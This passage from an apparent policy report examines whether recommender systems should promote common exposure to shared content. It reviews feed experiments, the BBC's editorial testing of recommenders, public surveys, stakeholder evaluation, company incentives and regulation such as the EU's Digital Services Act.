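A 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and co-authors, published in 2026, had a similar result for polarisation but not for opinions. *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) reports that switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved their views on several issues to the right. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect. One explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then remained in their chronological feeds. A short trial that removes an algorithm can therefore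 underestimate the effects the algorithm has already had.

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can run trials there without a browser extension. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American partisans, who received an engagement-based, chronological or diversified feed. Diversifying feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing users' enjoyment, but these results don't show whether people's attitudes changed.

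### Volunteers, browser extensions and scoring errors

The experiment on X altered feeds for only a week, and its final survey came the day after the study ended, so it can't show whether the change in warmth lasted. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran longer, but only 3,739 of its 9,386 participants completed the last survey. Dropout rates were similar in all groups, which makes the comparison fairer, but people who stay in a study for months may respond differently from those who leave.

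The volunteers were also unusual. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit their sample, 62% of which leaned Democratic. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The effect they found would probably be smaller among users who see little political content.

Browser extensions can make the effects of re-ranking look smaller than they would be on a whole platform. They don't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens, so participants still saw ordinary feeds for much of the day. Extensions also don't change the incentives of people who post. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking teaches people what spreads and gradually changes what everyone can see. If a platform stopped rewarding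 outrage, people might post less of it, but no trial of individual users can measure this.

The scoring model also makes errors. Piccardi and colleagues report that their model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But when few posts are hostile, even an accurate model flags many harmless ones. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it flags 90 hostile posts and 45 harmless ones, so a third of the posts it moves down are harmless. Stray and colleagues had to remove a score for nuance because it mostly measured comment length.

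Such errors don't invalidate the measured effects, because participants saw the rankings with the mistakes included. But they make it harder to tell which kind of content caused the effects, and they may be unfair to some authors.

### Evidence on common exposure

None of these trials reported how much users' feeds overlapped. The two Uprank rankers only reordered posts that each user's platform had already supplied, so they probably changed overlap very little. One of them still reduced polarisation, which suggests that feeds can become less divisive without overlapping more.

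Diverse Approval probably increased overlap the most. It drew its posts from one pool for all users, without personalisation, and made sure that at least 15% of each batch was political or social content. It had no significant effect on polarisation, but this is weak evidence about the value of shared content, because the 1,433 people who received it were scattered across the United States and few could have discussed a post with a friend or colleague who had also seen it. A better test would give the same posts to whole towns or groups of friends and compare them with others that kept personalised feeds.

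Common exposure can also have bad effects if the shared content is hostile. In the experiment on X that increased the number of hostile posts in feeds, the extra posts came from other participants' feeds. Participants may therefore have seen more of the same posts, but they became colder towards the other party.

Add News came closest to testing commonality. Like interleaved promotion, it gave each user well-matched items from a category that someone else had chosen, here posts from 95 reliable news outlets. It reduced polarisation but made users' experiences worse, and participants did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Each survey tested only five headlines, so it could have missed a small improvement. The added news would raise familiarity as measured by the commonality metric even if users learned nothing from it.

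## Who chooses the goals and how much utility to give up

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers decided that people should see more reliable news, and the people who received it enjoyed their feeds slightly less. Someone had to judge that the news was worth the loss. Commercial recommenders involve similar judgements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) points out that developers choose the criteria a recommender uses. People disagree about whether common exposure should be one of those criteria, who has the right to add it, and how much ranking utility it is worth.

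### The case for common exposure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that democracy needs more than the freedom to choose what to read and watch. People should also come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should share some experiences. General-interest newspapers and broadcasters used to provide both, creating what Sunstein calls "a shared experience, a social glue" in Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* (2009). In an interview published by Harvard Law School, Sunstein says there is plenty of diversity online but many people like to isolate themselves from it.

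Ferraro and colleagues make a more demanding argument, drawing on co-author Georgina Born's research on public service media. Public broadcasters have traditionally aimed for diversity and for *universality*, which includes giving the whole population some cultural experiences in common. Both aims support cultural citizenship, which some theorists treat as a fourth stage of citizenship after the civil, political and social ones. It includes a right to be visible in the shared culture and to have one's group portrayed with dignity. Ferraro and colleagues apply these ideas to films, music and books as well as news. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that compassion between citizens depends on access to varied culture that engages their emotions.

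The arguments from social glue and from cultural citizenship can support different recommendations. According to Ofcom's *Media Nations* (2026), the share of people in the UK who watch live or recorded television in a given week fell from 71% in 2022 to 54% in 2025, yet England's semi-final in the 2026 football World Cup had a peak audience of 24 million. A match like that is social glue in Sunstein's sense, but it does little for cultural citizenship, which requires everyone to encounter work by groups that the most popular programmes tend to leave out.

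### Objections

Replying to Sunstein in *Shaking Hands*, the sociologist Michael Schudson accepts that a healthy public sphere needs common experience but doubts that the media are its only source. He argues that people also share the experiences of everyday life, which are not generally diminishing and may be growing. If he is right, there is less reason for a recommender to give up utility to create common experience. His reply is weaker against the argument from cultural citizenship, because people can have a great deal in common with their neighbours and colleagues and still know nothing about a minority's culture.

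Others would leave the choice to users. Sunstein argues that what one person learns can benefit others, so people who consider only their own interests will consume too little information. A book review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond doubts that this matters much in practice, since one person's failure to read something doesn't stop others from looking it up. This is a good answer for facts, but not for conversations like the one that made Ana and Ben better off watching the same comedy.

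A related objection is that promoting documentaries to people who prefer thrillers is paternalistic. A common reply is that what a service shows people already affects their choices, and that what they encounter shapes their tastes. This is true, but it shows only that a service will influence users' tastes either way, not that an editor would do it better than an algorithm trained on clicks.

The charge of paternalism only partly applies to common exposure, because paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and much of the case for common exposure concerns the good of others. If a minority's standing in society depends on everyone knowing its culture, then reserving one in ten recommendation slots for that culture places a small burden on each user for the minority's benefit. The burden is small partly because users can scroll past the item. But imposing it still requires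 legitimate authority. A public broadcaster can point to its legal remit and public accountability, while a music app has only its terms of service.

Critics can also object that "common culture" often means the majority's culture. From the 1920s to the 1980s, public service broadcasters largely assumed that their audience was a homogeneous national public. A list of the most popular items can unintentionally repeat this mistake. The commonality metric avoids it if editors choose under-represented categories, but those categories then compete for limited space. Editors have to decide which minorities' work everyone will see, because no metric can settle that question.

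The categories are also open to dispute. If a service promotes "West African films", it treats a Nigerian comedy and a Senegalese documentary as interchangeable and makes origin the most important thing about each film. Ferraro and colleagues call this risk *reification*, which means treating a changing social category as if it were fixed. They criticise existing fairness measures for it, but their own metric also needs a yes-or-no label for every film.

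### Editors who answer to a community

Their solution is to make editors answerable to what Born calls a *value community*, so that their authority comes from this relationship rather than from personal taste. A value community is a group of people who share a cultural interest and know a lot about it, such as the followers of a musical genre. Members differ in expertise and often disagree, but they develop a rough and changing consensus about which work matters and how it relates to social identity. An editor draws on that consensus to choose categories, uses the commonality metric to check whether the recommender is spreading them, and revises them as the community's opinion changes.

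The proposal addresses the problem of fixed categories quite well. People who follow West African cinema would probably notice that a single label hides the differences between Nigerian and Senegalese films, and could ask for two. But revising the categories makes it harder to track progress, because a fall in commonality could come from the new labels and not from the recommender. A broadcaster could avoid this by scoring the recommender with both sets of labels for a few months.

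The proposal is less helpful on legitimacy. Ferraro and colleagues don't specify who belongs to a community, how it would overrule an editor, or what happens when two communities want the same place in the list. Jazz followers can say which jazz deserves attention, but they are poor judges of how much space jazz should get compared with folk music. They also have no special authority over the users who would give up some utility. A summary of discussions in the British Academy's *Principles of Public Service Media* also recommends involving communities and building from the bottom up, but someone would still have to divide the space between communities.

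### How the BBC turned values into tests

The BBC has a public mission to inform, educate and entertain, and its charter lists purposes such as impartial news and serving the UK's diverse communities. Its data scientists found no established metric that captured these values. Instead of inventing one, they built editors' judgement into the development process:

1. Data scientists compare algorithms on offline accuracy and coverage.
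2. Editors and product managers decide whether each algorithm's trade-offs, such as higher accuracy but lower coverage, are acceptable for the service in question.
3. Editors compile a list of difficult content to stress-test the system, including items on political, legal or distressing subjects.
4. Editors rate the prototype's recommendations one by one on a purpose-built scale and add comments.
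5. Data scientists adjust the algorithm and add rules that block certain content or move it up or down. The editors then rate the results again, until the scores pass a threshold.
6. The team monitors the system before release. Audiences get it only if it stays above the quality threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.

This procedure treats editorial quality as a minimum requirement, so a recommender can't make up for an offensive pairing of articles by getting more clicks. Once a system meets it, however, clicks matter again. As of 2023, the BBC still measured the success of its live recommenders by click rate, an approach its team called naive.

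The tests also can't assess common exposure, because an editor who rates one recommendation at a time can spot an unsuitable item but can't see whether two users' lists have anything in common. This matters for the BBC because it is obliged to serve everyone in the UK, and its product managers said they had no good solution for universality. The team considered showing a personalised row of programmes alongside a row that editors choose and an algorithm orders. If everyone's second row has the same programmes, the service gets some common exposure by giving up a known amount of space.

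Editors can also use the second step, choosing between working systems, to decide how much utility to give up. Few people can say whether common exposure deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, but an editor can compare lists from several systems and choose which to publish. If an editor using a weighted sum chooses system B over A and D from the earlier example, the weight on common exposure must be between 0.2 and about 0.45. A few more comparisons would narrow the range or show that the editor's choices are inconsistent. Because NDCG is a poor guide to what users lose, editors should also see the results of a live trial before they decide.

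Other public broadcasters use editors' judgement more directly. Meese and Herbertson describe a system at Swedish Radio in which journalists label each story by whether it serves key public service goals, and the algorithm uses the labels. This gives many journalists some influence over the ranking, though they are assessing their own newsroom's work.

### Letting users set the weights

A slider that lets each user choose between "more for me" and "more of what others are watching" would address the objection that the system is paternalistic. This kind of control works well for individual diversity, because a user who asks for more variety gets it regardless of what other people do.

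Common exposure is harder to achieve when each user sets the trade-off with a slider. If 10% of users choose a shared list, only 1% of random pairs of users will both have it. Even if half choose it, only 25% of pairs will. Someone who values shared experience might leave the slider alone because too few others have moved it, even though everyone would prefer that most people did. A service could reduce this problem by letting groups of friends switch together, or by making the shared list the default and letting people opt out, though whoever sets the default would then have much of the power that the slider was meant to give users.

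### Asking the public

Surveys could give the whole population a say without requiring everyone to adjust a slider. Meese and Herbertson's planned survey of Australians, part of a 2025 method that they call *civic ground truth*, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. The method has five steps:

1. Collect every article published in one month on News.com.au, one of Australia's most visited commercial news sites.
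2. Use software to score each headline on features such as *prominence* (how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the people and things it mentions), emotional tone, and *surprise* (how unusual its combinations of words are).
3. Group articles with similar features, and draw a sample from every group.
4. Ask a nationally representative panel to rate the sampled articles for personal interest and public interest, and to answer questions about their own civic attitudes.
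5. Train a model to predict the ratings from the features, and use its predictions to re-rank other news.

The second step may be the weakest. A headline about a hospital's waiting times and one about a football club's finances could have the same prominence, tone and surprise, but very different public value. A model that uses only these features would give both the same score. The planned tests on held-out ratings should show how often this happens.

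The ratings also depend on how the researchers frame the questions. Participants read a description of the public interest before they start rating, so Meese and Herbertson acknowledge that the method is not wholly bottom-up. They also expect some people to give answers that seem respectable, and others to call a story important without wanting to read it.

Averaging the answers can bring back the problem of majority culture. Suppose a tenth of the population speaks a minority language and rates a story about its schools 5 out of 5, while everyone else gives it 2. The story averages 2.3 and ranks below a report on roadworks that everybody rates 3. Meese and Herbertson want to prevent majority opinion from overriding minority views, and propose separate scores for people with different civic priorities. But if each group gets the news it considers important, the language story will reach mainly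 the people who speak the language, which protects the minority's choices but not its cultural citizenship.

### Listing everyone with a stake

In *Multistakeholder evaluation*, Burke and colleagues start with those a recommender affects and distinguish six kinds of stakeholder: people who receive recommendations; providers of items; those further upstream, such as songwriters; those downstream, such as children whose teachers are recommended children's books; the organisation that runs the system; and third parties, such as regulators. Researchers then identify each group's values, turn them into goals, and choose a measure for each goal. For a music service, the measures might include royalties for songwriters and ticket sales for concert venues.

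This process can reveal a conflict that a single utility score hides, but it doesn't determine how much weight each group should have. It can also miss common exposure, which benefits a population with no obvious representative, for example by giving two strangers a film to talk about. Concert venues can send someone to argue for ticket sales, but nobody has the job of arguing for common exposure unless a regulator or a public broadcaster takes it on.

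When nobody deliberately chooses a recommender's goals, they can end up depending on what data is available. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found that 98 of 171 technical papers that built and tested news recommenders between 2022 and 2024 used the same Microsoft News dataset. It records which articles people saw and clicked, which is enough to train a system to predict clicks but not to show readers a range of viewpoints. Without better data, most researchers can't test recommenders designed for different models of democracy.

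### Why a company may refuse a small loss

Companies already give up some ranking utility when doing so makes them money. Burke and colleagues quote a notice on a Spotify web page saying that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations. A company would therefore probably object to common exposure because it would bear the cost while other people got most of the benefit, not because it puts users' preferences above everything else.

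Suppose a platform earns £100 million a year from advertising and has fixed costs of £80 million. If common exposure reduces viewing by 1%, and advertising income falls in proportion, profit drops by 5%, from £20 million to £19 million. If viewing fell by 17%, as time on X did under the Diverse Approval ranker, profit would drop to £3 million. Advertisers don't pay for the social benefits of shared experience, and a competitor that kept its feed fully personalised could attract the users who were least happy with the change.

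Variety within each user's list is easier to defend to shareholders than common exposure. If users with broad tastes stay longer because they hear varied music, a company could recover a short-term loss through subscriptions. Common exposure could also bring in subscriptions if people joined a service to keep up with their friends, but the company would have an incentive to promote whatever attracted the most subscribers, and that might never include a minority's films.

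A broadcaster funded by a licence fee gets the same amount from a household that watches for ten hours a week as from one that watches for nine, so it can more easily accept a small fall in viewing time. Losing viewers altogether is more serious, because a public broadcaster has to serve everyone and those who leave may stop supporting the fee.

This gives a public body a limit on how much utility to sacrifice. Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 users currently see a documentary, and half of those who stay would see it if the service promoted it. Promotion then increases the number of viewers as long as more than 400 people stay. But if the goal is for everyone to see the documentary, even a few departures are a failure, because people who leave won't see anything the service promotes.

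### What the Digital Services Act requires

Law can reduce the competitive disadvantage by imposing the same duty on every company. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommenders on online platforms, with stricter rules for *very large* ones, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. People vs Big Tech, a campaign coalition, lists the main duties, which bear on common exposure in different ways:

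| Article | Duty | Possible effect on common exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the recommender's main parameters, and any options for changing them | Users could learn whether the system considers what others see |
| 34 | Very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to media pluralism | A platform could treat fragmentation as a risk |
| 35 | Very large platforms must take measures against those risks | A platform could respond by promoting shared content |
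| 38 | Very large platforms must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender | Users could choose a list that is the same for everyone |

None of these articles sets a target for common exposure or diversity. Article 38 comes closest to providing a shared list, but a platform might instead offer a chronological feed of the accounts each user follows, which differs between users. Users must also opt in, so few pairs of them will share a list unless many do. Compliance is also in dispute, and in March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi (2026) brought a complaint about YouTube's recommender under Article 38.

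The risk duties leave more room for interpretation. *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (Szymielewicz, 2026) examines how regulators could use them to push platforms towards algorithms that serve the public interest. But media pluralism is closer to aggregate diversity than to common exposure, so a platform might describe highly fragmented feeds as a success in its risk report.

### A right to constructive optimisation

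Some legal scholars want a stronger standard. *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, a 2025 article by Laurens Naudts and co-authors, argues that the largest platforms perform a public function, so people can make claims on them as citizens as well as consumers. The article draws two values from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: self-development, the chance to explore and develop one's interests, and self-determination, a say in the conditions that govern one's life.

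*Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) turned an earlier version of the idea into draft legal text. The draft would require companies to consider the legitimate interests of users and social groups when they design, run and evaluate a recommender. Companies would have to prove that they had done so and publish enough information for outsiders to check.

Micklitz and colleagues considered an amendment to the DSA unrealistic, so the proposal would work mainly by changing how courts and regulators interpret existing law. Under Article 27, a platform would have to disclose the economic and societal goals of its recommender. Under Article 34, a platform that couldn't explain how it had involved the affected groups would face a presumption of systemic risk. A platform that optimised only for its own interests would breach its professional duties, and this would count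 as an unfair commercial practice if it also distorted consumers' economic behaviour or harmed fundamental interests.

This would force companies to justify their choice of goals, but it would not tell them how much utility to give up. The draft refers to people's "true considered interests", which may differ from what they click on. Someone has to decide what those interests are, so the objection about paternalism applies again. The requirement to consult affected groups partly answers it, but a company could hold consultations, publish the documents and barely change its ranking.

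### Rules on finding local content

The DSA covers platforms that carry material from their users, so it generally doesn't apply to a film service that licenses its catalogue. Other laws require such services to promote local or regional work. The EU's 2018 revision of its audiovisual rules requires on-demand services to have at least 30% European works in their catalogues and to give those works prominence. Canada's 2023 Online Streaming Act lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions on how easily people can discover Canadian programmes, but the regulator can't require a particular algorithm.

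A catalogue quota has little direct effect on exposure. A service with 300 European films out of 1,000 meets the 30% requirement even if none appears in anyone's top five recommendations, and it can give them prominence through a separate section that few people open. Canada's approach could go further if the regulator set a target for what users see and left the method to each company. The target could be based on commonality or on the share of users who see at least one Canadian programme, though the regulator would need access to companies' logs to check it.

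The UK's Media Act 2024 provides for public broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer, to have prominent positions on smart televisions. This helps viewers find the apps but doesn't determine what the apps recommend. In *Behind the Screen*, Benest, Birchall and colleagues (2025) warn that at-risk genres are becoming less visible on public broadcasters' streaming services, so a viewer could open iPlayer every evening and still rarely see them.
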